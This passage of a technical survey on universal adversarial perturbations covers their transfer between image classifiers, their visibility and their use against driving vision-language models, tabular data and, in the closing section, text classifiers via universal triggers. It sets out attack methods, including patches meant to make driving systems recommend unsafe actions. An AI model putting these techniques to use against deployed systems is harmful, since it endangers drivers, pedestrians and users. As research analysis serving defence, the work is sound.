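On networks other than the source, the ratios range from 39.2% to 74.0%. The lowest is far above the 10% for random noise on CaffeNet at the ℓ2 budget. The perturbation computed on VGG-19 stayed above 53% on every other network, and the one computed on VGG-16 had a minimum of 55.8%.

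Perturbations transferred best between networks of similar design. Those transferred between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in depth, fooled the target network on about 73% of images, as did those transferred between the two shallow networks, VGG-F and CaffeNet. A perturbation's fooling rate on its own network was a poor predictor of how well it transferred. The perturbations for VGG-F and CaffeNet had the highest fooling rates on their own networks but averaged only 50% on the others. Those for VGG-16 and VGG-19 had the lowest rates on their own networks but transferred best.

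Transfer was also asymmetric. VGG-16's perturbation fooled VGG-F on 63.4% of images, but VGG-F's fooled VGG-16 on only 42.1%. The cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, so alignment alone cannot explain the difference. VGG-F is easier to fool, which explains part of it. Dividing each figure by the target's fooling ratio under its own perturbation gives 68% and 54%, a smaller gap.

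There seems to be no equally complete cross-model table for image transformers.

### Nearby decision boundaries

Models would fail on the same perturbations if their decision boundaries lay close together. Tramèr and colleagues measured how close the boundaries were for a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST. From each test digit, they moved along three lines: towards the nearest digit of another class, towards an adversarial example and towards a random image. They recorded where each model's prediction changed.

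For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either one. In the direction of another class, for example, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units from the digit in ℓ2 distance, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of it. The main exception was that the gaps along adversarial directions were much larger when the support vector machine was the source model. The group suspected this was because their version trained a separate classifier to tell each of the ten digits from all the others.

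A small gap between two models' decision boundaries along an adversarial direction is almost the same thing as transfer, so measuring that gap describes transfer more than it explains it. The boundaries were also close in directions unrelated to any attack, which is more informative.

The measurements also show how far a perturbation must go past the source model's boundary to cross the target's. Between two neural networks, the average distance to the source's boundary was 1.64 and the average gap between the boundaries was 0.32, so a perturbation of about 1.96 would typically cross both. When the target had been trained on adversarial examples, the gap grew to 0.63 and the total to 2.27, still well below the budget of 5. A minimal perturbation stops at the source's boundary and doesn't cover the gap, so Demontis and colleagues raise the loss as far as the budget allows instead of looking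 for the smallest change.

### Shared adversarial directions

Tramèr and colleagues also counted the perpendicular directions in which a digit is vulnerable. Suppose the source misclassifies it once its loss has risen by γ. To first order, a perturbation r of length ξ is enough if r·ĝ ≥ γ. Let

α = γ / (ξ‖ĝ‖)

be the required rise as a fraction of the largest possible one. (The paper prints this fraction upside down.) The number of perpendicular perturbations that meet the condition is at most 1/α², because the squared components of a unit vector along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If the budget allows five times the required rise, α is 0.2 and there can be 25 directions.

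The group constructed such directions for MNIST digits, with an ℓ2 limit of 5, and tested them on a second network. The table gives averages for two pairs of networks.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random perturbations from their span that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
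| Random perturbations from their span that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The figure of about 25 shared dimensions therefore applies to small fully connected networks. The convolutional pair, which is closer to the image classifiers discussed so far, shared only about two. Two random 25-dimensional subspaces of the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images almost never share a direction, so chance cannot explain the 25 shared dimensions. But the result still depends on gradient alignment, because the method builds all its directions around the source's gradient. If the target's gradient is similar, many of the same directions will work on the target too.

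These directions also differ from digit to digit. The shared directions can explain the transfer of universal perturbations only if they are also common to different images. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such an overlap by comparing the subspace along which LeNet's boundary curves around many images with the corresponding subspace for Network in Network (NiN), another convolutional network.

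They measured the overlap by principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For example, two different planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line, so their first principal angle is zero and their second is the angle between the planes. For LeNet and NiN, the first few angles were very small, whereas two random 50-dimensional subspaces in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 images would have a first angle of about 75 degrees.

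The group found something similar on ImageNet. Along a fixed direction from CaffeNet's curved subspace, VGG-16's boundary was also positively curved in most of the slices they plotted. The group says that different networks share the subspace "to some extent", and the overlap is evidently partial, since CaffeNet's universal perturbation fooled VGG-16 on only 39.9% of images.

### Shared features and shared data

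Adversarial directions most likely overlap between models because models trained on similar data learn similar features. Lyu and colleagues proposed an early version of this explanation in 2015. They magnified gradient perturbations for MNIST digits tenfold and saw part of a 2 disappear so that it resembled a 7, a 3 become an 8, and a 6 become a 5. They suggested that perturbations generalise across models because each perturbation makes a small but meaningful change towards another class. Ilyas and colleagues later attributed transfer to non-robust features that different models share.

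Tramèr and colleagues showed that a transferable perturbation can be computed from the data alone, without a model. They took the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, scaled it to an ℓ2 length of 4, and shifted every digit towards the other class. The direction is universal because all the digits share it, and only the sign depends on a digit's class.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits (%) | Accuracy on shifted digits (%) |
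|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 39 |
| Quadratic | 99.3 | 51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3 | 43 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 76 |

People could easily read the shifted digits, though some contained a faint trace of the other digit. The same approach worked on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps used to train malware detectors. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

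The group proved that the shift transfers if a model's internal features largely preserve the direction between the two class averages. The convolutional network did not meet this condition, which fits its higher remaining accuracy. The experiment with the altered central pixels shows that models trained on identical images can rely on different features and therefore have different weaknesses.

Two models can have similar features even if their weights differ. Zhang and colleagues' survey of vision attacks cites work that found that different ImageNet models have dissimilar weights. This limits the older explanation, based on linear classifiers, that models share adversarial examples because they learn nearly the same weights.

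### The complexity of the source model

Some models are much better sources of transferable perturbations than others, and shared features do not explain why. Demontis and colleagues attribute part of the difference to complexity, a model's capacity to fit its training data. They varied it mainly through regularisation, which penalises large weights, and warn against comparing complexity across learning algorithms.

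They trained a more complex and a less complex version of each of several classifiers to tell 8s from 9s, using 5,900 digits to train the target models and a different 5,900 to train the source models. For each learning algorithm they could attack with gradients, the less complex version had smaller input gradients. This makes the simpler model harder to attack, because the bound ξ‖g‖ is lower and even a perfectly aligned attack can raise the loss only slightly.

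The group also found that simple models typically make better sources, because their loss changes less from one training set to another. They measure this by the variance of the loss at a given point over different training sets D:

V = E_D[ L² ] − ( E_D[ L ] )²

Suppose an attacker finds a point where a complex source model has a loss of 9, but four retrained copies of it have losses of 1, 8, 0 and 2. The attack has exploited a peak that most of the copies lack. If a simpler source model has a loss of 5 and its copies have losses of 4, 4, 4 and 3, the attack is weaker on the source, but its loss there better predicts how it will do on another model. The average loss across the source and its copies is 4 in both cases, but the variance is 14 for the complex model and 0.4 for the simpler one.

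The ImageNet table neither confirms nor refutes this account. VGG-16 was a better source than the deeper VGG-19, but only by about one percentage point. Across designs there is no clear order by depth, since GoogLeNet was a worse source than the much deeper ResNet-152.

### Universal perturbations can transfer less well

Park and colleagues found that targeted universal perturbations transferred less well between models than ordinary targeted ones. They computed both kinds on a ResNet-18 within the same budget, then tested them on a VGG16 and on another ResNet-18 trained from a different random start. Among the images that the source model misclassified after the attack, ordinary perturbations moved more to the target class on both networks, for all ten classes. If universality came from features that all models learn, the universal perturbations should have transferred better.

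Park and colleagues conclude that models share the non-robust features in universal perturbations less than those in ordinary ones. Consistent with this, they also found that a new network learns much less from universal perturbations than from ordinary ones.

However, the comparison may partly reflect how confidently the source model was wrong. An ordinary perturbation is tailored to a single image and can push it far past the source's decision boundary. A universal perturbation has to work on many images, so it may push some of them only just across. Counting only the images that fool the source does not correct for this difference in distance, which affects transfer. An experimenter could test this explanation by shrinking the ordinary perturbations until the source misclassified both sets of images by the same average margin.

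The result is a reason not to treat a perturbation's success across images as evidence that it will work across models. It is consistent with the ImageNet table, where an untargeted perturbation succeeds if it changes the label to any other.

### Overfitting to the source model

An attack can also transfer less well as it becomes more precise on the source model. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that iterative attacks transfer worse than one-step attacks and that transferability may fall as an attack gets stronger on the source. They also cite researchers who dispute this and made iterative attacks transfer well by guiding the gradients better.

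On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues observed a clear case of perturbations overfitting to the source network. One of their attacks used the network's weights to find a misclassified point within the region around a digit where the network is exactly linear. It succeeded on the source for 93% of digits, but only 17% of its perturbations transferred, compared with 95% for the one-step gradient method. Even when they looked for several perpendicular perturbations per digit, none of the successful ones transferred for 70% of the digits. The attack may also have found smaller perturbations that went less far past the source's decision boundary, so overfitting may not fully explain the low transfer rate.

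A perturbation overfits when it depends on details of the source model that other models lack. The attacker fits δ to one model, just as training fits a model to one dataset, and each further step can exploit irregularities that training on different data would have removed. At a budget of 16/255, plain projected gradient descent transferred far less often than the best attack in the comparison, so the number of steps alone does not determine how well a perturbation transfers.

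### Averaging over several source models

An attacker can reduce overfitting by computing one perturbation against several models, called an ensemble. To see why, suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a common part of length 1 and a model-specific part of length 3, and that the model-specific parts are at right angles to one another and to the common part. Averaging the gradients of K models leaves the common part unchanged but shrinks the model-specific part to length 3/√K. The table gives the cosine between this average and a single model's gradient.

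| Source models (K) | Cosine with each source | Cosine with an unseen target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| no limit | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The perturbation becomes weaker on each source model and stronger on models the attacker has not used, which would produce the reported trade-off between strength and transfer. The gain in transfer is limited because the attacker cannot learn what is unique to the target from any number of source models. It is also smaller if the sources resemble one another. For example, VGG-16 and VGG-19 probably share much that a transformer lacks, so some of it would remain after averaging their gradients.

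Optimising a perturbation over a base set of images helps it work on unseen images, because this averages away what is particular to any one image. For the perturbation to work on unseen models as well, an attacker has to average over both images and models.

### A test on driving models

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well attacks transfer between Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three systems that take in camera images and recommend driving actions in text. The systems use different image encoders and language models, and connect the two in different ways. The attacks were visible patches, not small perturbations.

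The group placed the patches in CARLA, a driving simulator. At a crosswalk, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the system recommend driving on while a pedestrian crossed. On a highway, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a barrier. To compute each patch, the group tried random variations and moved towards those that brought the system's answers closer to the desired one. This required about 6,000 queries per patch but no access to gradients. The group ran five trials of 8 to 12 frames for each pair of patch and system.

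The table gives success rates in per cent at the crosswalk.

| Patch computed on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| All three | 64.3 | 69.8 | 63.5 |

On the highway, transferred patches succeeded 61.7% to 74.3% of the time. Luo and colleagues achieved only 10% between two vision-language models, but they used small perturbations and required the model to output one exact word.

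Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate as a patch's success on the target model divided by its success on its source model. They report rates from 0.73 to 0.91 at the crosswalk, with Dolphins the most exposed to other systems' patches. However, they print a rate of 0.85 for LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive, while their formula gives 72.1/71.7 = 1.01. With this correction, OmniDrive is the most exposed, as other systems' patches transfer to it at an average rate of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for Dolphins. The highway results contain the same error.

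The correction also weakens the paper's argument that the image encoder drives transfer. That argument is based on Dolphins and LeapVAD both using encoders based on a model called CLIP, while OmniDrive uses a variant called EVA-CLIP. But LeapVAD's patch worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins.

Surprisingly, each system was also more vulnerable to a patch computed on one of the other two than to the joint patch computed on all three. Averaging over the systems should reduce success on each one, but the patches that did better had not been tuned on the target at all. The random search may not have found the best joint patch, and with five trials per pair, some of the differences could be due to chance. The baseline was a site with no patch, so the experiment also doesn't show how much an ordinary poster would have distracted the systems.

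### Attacks on internal representations

All these perturbations change the input, which every model receives in the same form. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares such input attacks with representation attacks, which change a model's internal activations. In its experiments on image classifiers, the input attacks adjusted pixels to raise the probability of a chosen label. The representation attacks added a perturbation to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9 and passed the result through the remaining layers. Both kinds fooled the models they were computed on. Input attacks could transfer to other classifiers, but there was little or no evidence that representation attacks could. The attacks on layer 1 came closest to transferring.

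An attack on activations can fail to transfer even between models that behave identically. For example, suppose a network has a hidden layer of two units, and a copy has those units swapped, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. The copy produces the same output as the original for every image, so any input perturbation works equally well on both. But adding (1, 0) to the hidden layer changes one feature in the original and a different feature in the copy. Separately trained networks have no common numbering of their units, and they usually differ in more than the order.

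The result is therefore consistent with shared features, because two networks can respond to the same pattern in an image and store it in different units. Attacks that choose pixel changes by their effect on a hidden layer, such as the singular-vector method, could also still transfer, because they act through the input.

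## What generality costs in visibility

A perturbation that has to work on many images or against several models must meet more requirements than one built for a single image and model, so it usually has to be larger. A larger change may be easier to see, but most papers measure only the perturbation's size, which is not the same as its visibility.

### Why equal norms can look different

Two perturbations with the same norm can differ in how visible they are. If every pixel in a patch of clear sky has the value 100, raising them all by 10 makes the patch slightly brighter. Raising a random half by 10 and lowering the rest by 10 covers it with grain, which most people would notice sooner, even though both changes have the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. An ℓ2 limit also lets an attacker choose how to spread the change. An ℓ2 norm of 2,000 is enough to alter every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture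 by about 5, or every value in a 6-by-6-pixel spot by about 190.

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives examples in which the norm of a perturbation doesn't match how visible it is. Rotating a photograph slightly is almost invisible but produces a large norm, while removing a few important edges can change what people see even though the norm is small.

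Structural measures try to do better by comparing patterns instead of single pixels. The best known is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares two versions of a small patch. Let m and m′ be their average brightness, s² and s′² their variances, and c the covariance between them. For pixel values from 0 to 255, the usual formula is

SSIM = (2mm′ + 6.5)(2c + 58.5) / ( (m² + m′² + 6.5)(s² + s′² + 58.5) )

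Identical patches score 1, the brightened sky scores 0.995, and the grainy sky scores 0.37. A gravel patch with a variance of 2,500 scores 0.98 with the same grain added, because its texture hides the grain.

The last comparison suggests that a universal perturbation may be more visible than a tailored one of equal norm. An attacker who knows the image can put most of the change into textured areas, where it is harder to see, whereas a universal perturbation affects smooth areas such as sky as well as textured ones such as gravel.

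Another common measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), gives no information beyond the ℓ2 norm for images of the same size. It is 10·log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the average squared change per value, so brightening a sky evenly and adding grain to it get the same score if the two changes have the same ℓ2 norm. Learned measures such as LPIPS pass the original and perturbed images through a trained network and compare the activations, usually with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A perturbation that disrupts other networks could therefore also distort these measures.

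These measures can rank the same attacks differently. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) compared versions of projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ version scored as slightly less visible than the ℓ1 version on PSNR (31.3 against 30.2) and SSIM (0.956 against 0.944), where higher is better, and on LPIPS (0.0076 against 0.0080), where lower is better. A fourth measure, probably the earth mover's distance, reversed the order, with 0.56 for ℓ∞ and 0.14 for ℓ1.

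### Tests with viewers

Researchers can measure visibility directly by asking people, whose answers are consistent enough to be useful. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty participants each saw a picture next to up to 20 altered versions and picked the five closest to it. They largely agreed with one another, but their ranking differed from the ranking by ℓ1 norm.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested more measures against human behaviour and rejected all of them: every pixel norm, the earth mover's distance, SSIM and distances between a deep network's internal representations. It also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of the 27 used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception.

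*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) was more favourable to learned measures. Viewers saw the results of seven attacks at three strengths each, and LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet correlated well with how perceptible the changes were. Both results can hold, because a measure may follow the average over many pictures and still be wrong about individual ones. The paper also compared attacks at equal perceptibility instead of equal norm, which would be the right way to compare universal and tailored perturbations.

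Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their universal perturbations "quasi-imperceptible" based on small norms and sample pictures, but did not test them on viewers. There seems to be no study in which viewers compared universal and tailored perturbations of equal strength, so the comparisons below mostly concern size.

### The smallest perturbation that can work

The ceiling on the fooling-ratio curve also gives a smallest size for any chosen ratio. If v fools a share 1 − δ of inputs, then at least that share of inputs have minimal perturbations r(x) no larger than v. Hence

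‖v‖ ≥ the (1 − δ)-quantile of ‖r(x)‖

where the quantile is the smallest size that at least a share 1 − δ of the minimal perturbations do not exceed. Suppose ten images have minimal perturbations of length 20, 30, 35, 40, 45, 55, 60, 80, 120 and 300. No perturbation shorter than 80 can fool eight of them.

Adding requirements cannot reduce the minimum size of a perturbation that meets them all. Any perturbation that fools a model on images A, B and C also fools it on A and B, so the smallest one that works on all three is at least as large as the smallest one that works on A and B. The same holds for adding another model or camera angle. It does not always hold when the attacker only needs to succeed on a percentage of the images, such as 80% of a collection, because adding easy images to the collection could reduce the size needed.

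In the example, the median is 50. If the smallest single perturbation that fools eight images had a length of 400, it would be eight times as long as the median. The hard images account for a factor of 80/50 = 1.6, because even an attacker who tailored a perturbation to each image would need lengths of up to 80 to fool eight of them. Using the same pattern for every image accounts for the remaining factor of 400/80 = 5.

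The trade-off can never favour the attacker, but the size of this second factor depends on how the model's decision boundaries are arranged around the data. If every image had the same minimal perturbation, the factor would be 1. Suppose instead that the boundaries are flat, and that one image changes label after a move of 3 to the right and another after a move of 4 upwards. The smallest perturbation that fools both has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, while the quantile bound is 4. With m groups of images that each need a move of the same length in a different perpendicular direction, the factor is √m. For two images on opposite sides of the boundary in the two-label linear model, no perturbation fools both.

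The bound also applies to visibility on each image. If a universal perturbation v fools an image, v is at least as visible on that image as the least visible perturbation that fools it, under any measure of visibility. But the universal perturbation with the smallest norm need not be the least visible one, so we can't infer how much extra visibility universality requires from how much extra norm it requires.

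### The price on ImageNet

The lengths already derived from the 2016 CaffeNet results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much more visible a perturbation must be to be general. The last column of the table shows how much each value would change if a perturbation of that length were spread evenly over all 150,528 values.

| | ℓ2 length | Share of the image's length | Change per value |
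|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal perturbation for a typical image | 50 | 0.1% | 0.13 |
| Universal perturbation | 2,000 | 4% | 5 |
| Random noise | 20,000 | 40% | 52 |
| The image itself | 50,000 | 100% | 129 |

The universal perturbation is 40 times as long as the minimal one and a tenth as long as the noise. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, a change of 5 per value is faint, while a change of 52 covers the picture with obvious noise.

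The factor of forty probably overstates how much larger a universal perturbation must be. The group chose the length of 2,000 in advance and did not look for the smallest pattern that works. Later algorithms achieved higher fooling ratios within the same ℓ∞ budget, so they should need a smaller perturbation to match the original fooling ratio. The comparison is also between the perturbation needed for a typical image and a pattern that fools 85% of images, including some that are harder than average to fool. Using the average minimal perturbation of 64 that Jetley and colleagues measured on AlexNet would lower the factor to 31.

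Rounding pixels to whole numbers narrows the gap further, because it would erase most of a change of 0.13 per value. An attacker who saves the picture therefore needs a larger tailored perturbation than the one in the table. Comparable figures for recent classifiers do not seem to exist.

### How training changes the price

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen searched for the smallest universal perturbation in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018). They ran a universal version of projected gradient descent at one ℓ∞ budget, moved to a smaller budget if it succeeded and a larger one if it failed, and repeated this ten times. The results are upper limits on the smallest budget needed, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller one.

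They used this search to test a defence. Ordinary adversarial training computes a tailored perturbation for every training image and teaches the network to give the right label anyway. This also protects against universal perturbations, because a single fixed pattern can never raise the average loss more than the worst tailored patterns can:

loss on clean images ≤ loss under the worst universal perturbation ≤ loss under the worst tailored perturbations

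Adversarial training with perturbations tailored to each image prepares the network for a stronger attacker than necessary, which reduces its accuracy. Shared adversarial training instead splits each batch into groups and computes one perturbation per group. With groups of 64, a batch of 128 images needs only two perturbations. These are weaker than tailored perturbations and closer to universal ones, and they take no longer to compute.

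The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation size, on a scale from 0 to 255, that the group found to produce a 75% error rate. They used a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10 and a wide ResNet-50 for 200 ImageNet classes.

| Data | Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Smallest universal perturbation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 93.3 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | shared, mild | 93.4 | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | shared, stronger | 89.9 | 44.1 |
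| CIFAR-10 | tailored | 89.7 | 38.1 |
| ImageNet subset | ordinary | 77.6 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet subset | shared, mild | 77.4 | 14.9 |
| ImageNet subset | shared, stronger | 72.7 | 25.6 |
| ImageNet subset | tailored | 71.8 | 23.9 |

Training on shared perturbations tripled the size a universal attack needed, but lowered accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. Training on perturbations tailored to each input did nearly as well at similar accuracy, so most of the protection came from adversarial training in general. The individual figures are also noisy. One ImageNet network trained on shared perturbations of up to 8 failed at 12.7, while another trained on perturbations of up to 2 failed at 13.4.

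In the group's illustrations, the universal perturbation against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network looks like fine noise and nearly disappears when added to a picture. Against the shared-trained ImageNet network that held until 25.6, it is clearly visible. For the most heavily trained CIFAR-10 networks, the pattern hides a cat so completely that a person could not identify it either, so an error on that picture is no longer an adversarial mistake.

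In a third experiment, the group measured tailored and universal perturbations on the same network, which allows a direct comparison of their visibility. The network, FCN-8, labels every pixel of a street photograph as road, pedestrian, building and so on. The attack had to make it output one fixed street scene, whatever the photograph showed, with at least 95% of the pixels matching. Both kinds of adversarial training reduced the overlap between the network's predicted regions and the true ones on clean pictures from 49.3% to roughly 45%.

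| Training | Tailored perturbation (ℓ∞) | Universal perturbation (ℓ∞) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 2.8 | 19.9 | 7 |
| Tailored adversarial | 11 | 62.5 | 6 |
| Shared adversarial | 5.9 | 111.7 | 19 |

The ratio of universal to tailored perturbation size rose from about 7 to 19 while the architecture and the photographs stayed the same, so it depends on what the network has learned. Training on tailored perturbations made both attacks harder by about the same factor, so the ratio almost didn't change. These ratios are rough because each divides one upper limit by another and because the group tested the universal perturbations on only 16 photographs.

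Mummadi and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A tailored perturbation can both add parts of the target scene and erase parts of the original, such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal perturbation cannot erase edges, because their positions vary from image to image, so it has to add stronger patterns of the target. Training on shared perturbations mainly makes the network resistant to added patterns. They base this explanation on one illustrated photograph, but it fits the figures in the table. It also implies that some of the extra visibility arises because the attacker does not know the input, which no choice of algorithm can change.

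### Searching for size and effect together

Most attacks fix a budget and then look for the strongest pattern within it. An attacker can also reward small size during the search. In the evolutionary method of *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, from 2026, each candidate pattern v gets the score

fitness = misclassification rate − λ · max( 0, ‖v‖ − ε )

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A pattern that exceeds the limit ε can survive if it fools enough images, but the limit tightens from 85 to 35 over 64 generations. In early experiments the search kept getting stuck on one large random pattern from the first generation, so the method makes the best patterns compete again in every round.

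The perturbation's length fell from about 110 to 40, in the units the network uses after rescaling its inputs. In the illustrated run, the misclassification rate rose only from 51.6% to 54.7%, a difference of two images in a batch of 64, and the batches changed during the search. The search therefore mostly removed parts of the pattern that contributed little to misclassification.

The final pattern, computed on GoogLeNet, lowered that network's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. It also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% and that of ViT-B/16, an image transformer, from 81.1% to 58.2%. Its average squared change was below 50, compared with 394 for an earlier evolutionary method that lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6%. An average squared change of 50 corresponds to a length of about 2,740 on the usual pixel scale, so the new pattern is about as large as the universal perturbations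 of 2016. Its advantage over them is that the search does not need the network's gradients.

The paper measures visibility by the average squared change, which is a form of the ℓ2 norm. Its method therefore minimises the size of the change, and would rate the brightened sky and the grainy sky as equally visible. Replacing the norm in the penalty with SSIM or LPIPS, averaged over the base set, would make the penalty better match what people notice.

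### Perturbations that must survive transformation

A universal perturbation may change before it reaches the image. For example, an attacker who puts a transparent sticker on a camera lens cannot be sure of its exact angle or contrast. In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) tested the effect of slightly rotating, shifting or rescaling the pattern while leaving the photograph unchanged.

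They applied 738 random transformations to each pattern and counted how often it still changed the labels of more than 60% of test images. With that many samples, the measured share is within 5 percentage points of the true probability at least 95% of the time. The table shows the results on Inception-v3, in per cent, for patterns from the 2016 iterative algorithm and from a method that includes the transformations in its search.

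| Transformation of the pattern | 2016 algorithm: still above 60% | 2016 algorithm: average fooling ratio | New method: still above 60% | New method: average fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 2 pixels | 35.9 | 52.6 | 97.1 | 85.4 |
| Rotation of up to 20° | 0.0 | 16.3 | 93.2 | 81.3 |
| Smaller rotation, shift, shear, scaling and change of brightness together | 0.0 | 13.6 | 86.4 | 75.3 |

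Working across photographs thus did little to keep a pattern effective when the pattern alone was transformed. But when Xu and Singh applied the combined transformation to the photograph and the pattern together, the older pattern kept an average fooling ratio of 75.6%. Some of those errors occur because the network can misclassify transformed pictures even without the pattern.

The new patterns had the same ℓ2 limit as the old ones, and those that Xu and Singh display nearly reach it, so the experiment doesn't show how much larger a pattern must be to survive rotation. Xu and Singh judged from sample pictures that the two kinds were similarly imperceptible. The mathematical argument shows only that a pattern that works both before and after a rotation must be at least as large as the smallest one that works before it. The increase seems modest, because the new method found effective patterns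 within a limit that the older algorithm had used less well.

A pattern that survives one kind of change may not survive another. Patterns trained to survive simulated fog passed the 60% test for 95.2% of fog transformations but only 3.9% of JPEG compressions. Patterns trained on random mixtures of simple changes in colour, position and frequency passed at least 58.3% of the time for every kind of transformation tested.

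Defending against this narrower attack also sacrificed less accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a VGG16 that Xu and Singh trained on transformation-resistant universal perturbations kept a clean accuracy of 90.1%, compared with 83.5% after standard adversarial training. The new attack almost never passed the 60% test on either network.

### Data without a viewer

Xu and Singh also attacked a radio system that predicts the state of a mobile-phone channel. Their transformation-resistant signal lowered prediction quality by a median of 4.06 decibels, about twice as much as random noise (1.84) or an ordinary universal perturbation (1.91). Nobody looks at a radio signal, so visibility in the usual sense doesn't limit such an attack. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) makes a similar point about tabular data, for which imperceptibility needs a separate definition.

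One substitute is validity, meaning that the altered data must still obey the rules that real data obey. In a loan record, for example, the monthly payment has to match the amount and the interest rate. A record that breaks such a rule gives the attack away, however small the change. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write the rules as g(x) ≤ b and count an attack as successful only if

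g(x + v) ≤ b and the classifier gives the wrong label

The method searches for a short perturbation vector v and increases the penalty for each rule a record breaks and each record that keeps its label.

Some rules are harder to satisfy with a universal perturbation than with a tailored one. If a total must equal the sum of two entries, an attacker can raise one entry and the total by 10 in every record, and all the records stay valid. But if interest must equal the rate times the amount, raising the amount by 100 requires 5 more in interest in a record with a 5% rate and 10 more in a record with a 10% rate. No fixed change to the amount and the interest keeps both records valid unless the rates change too.

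The table gives success rates in per cent. The tailored attack had an ℓ2 limit of 0.4, apparently the same limit the universal attacks had.

| Data | Universal, 2016 algorithm | Universal, with constraints | Tailored, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 0.0 | 2.9 | 45.2 |
| Network traffic | 4.4 | 58.3 | 83.8 |
| Medical-device traffic | 0.0 | 75.4 | 97.8 |
| Water treatment | 0.0 | 49.6 | 91.2 |
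| Water distribution | 0.0 | 12.2 | 25.6 |

The zeros for the older algorithm may include many records that the classifier got wrong, because an attack that breaks a rule counts as a failure. The last two columns show that universality lowered the success rate by 13 to 42 points instead of requiring a larger perturbation. On the loan data, hardly any attacks still succeeded. Rules like the one about interest may be part of the reason, though Nishad and colleagues did not test this. All five tasks had only two labels, and the attack had to push records from one label to the other, so it avoided the problem of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary.

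The success rates also depend on how complete the rules are. For the two water plants, Nishad and colleagues had no list of rules, so they inferred a linear rule from normal sensor readings. They found that readings during incidents broke this rule far more than normal readings did. But a real plant also obeys non-linear physical laws, which some of the perturbations counted as valid might violate.

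## Universal attacks on text and multimodal models

Universal attacks also exist for systems that read text, but they need different definitions from attacks on images. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can't change a word by 2% the way they can change a pixel's value. A small change to a token's embedding gives a point that matches no token, and the nearest token is usually still the original one.

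The attacker therefore has to add or replace whole tokens, and the budget is measured in tokens, so the set of possible perturbations is finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token sequences, far too many to try. But there are only 50,000 single tokens, so an attacker can test them all and be certain of finding the best one for a given base set, which isn't possible when searching over image patterns.

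Most universal text attacks add words before or after the input and leave the input itself unchanged. A reader can always see the added words, so these attacks cannot be imperceptible in the earlier sense. Researchers instead require that the added words read like ordinary language (fluency) or that they leave the correct answer unchanged (preserved meaning).

### Triggers for text classifiers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted universal perturbations to text. Their universal trigger is a token sequence t that leads a model to one chosen answer ỹ when added to any input x from a dataset. They look for the sequence that solves

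minimise E[ L(θ, (t; x), ỹ) ]

where (t; x) is the input with the trigger attached. This is the targeted version of the average-loss objective for images. Gradients remain useful even though tokens are discrete. If g is the average gradient of the loss at a token's embedding e, replacing that token by one with embedding e′ changes the loss by about (e′ − e)·g. A change of word is a large step, however, so this estimate can only suggest candidates.

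Their first classifier labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It was a recurrent network that processed each sentence word by word in both directions. The group excluded any word on a list of sentiment terms from the trigger, so that it would not simply state an opinion. Three added words reduced accuracy on positive sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%, and three different words reduced accuracy on negative sentences from 86.6% to 23.6%. On positive sentences, accuracy fell to 46% with one added word and to 13% with ten.

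Each trigger changed labels in only one direction. A trigger that made the classifier label every review negative would not change its answers for negative reviews, just as no single vector could change more than half the labels in the two-label linear model. The two triggers correspond to v and −v.

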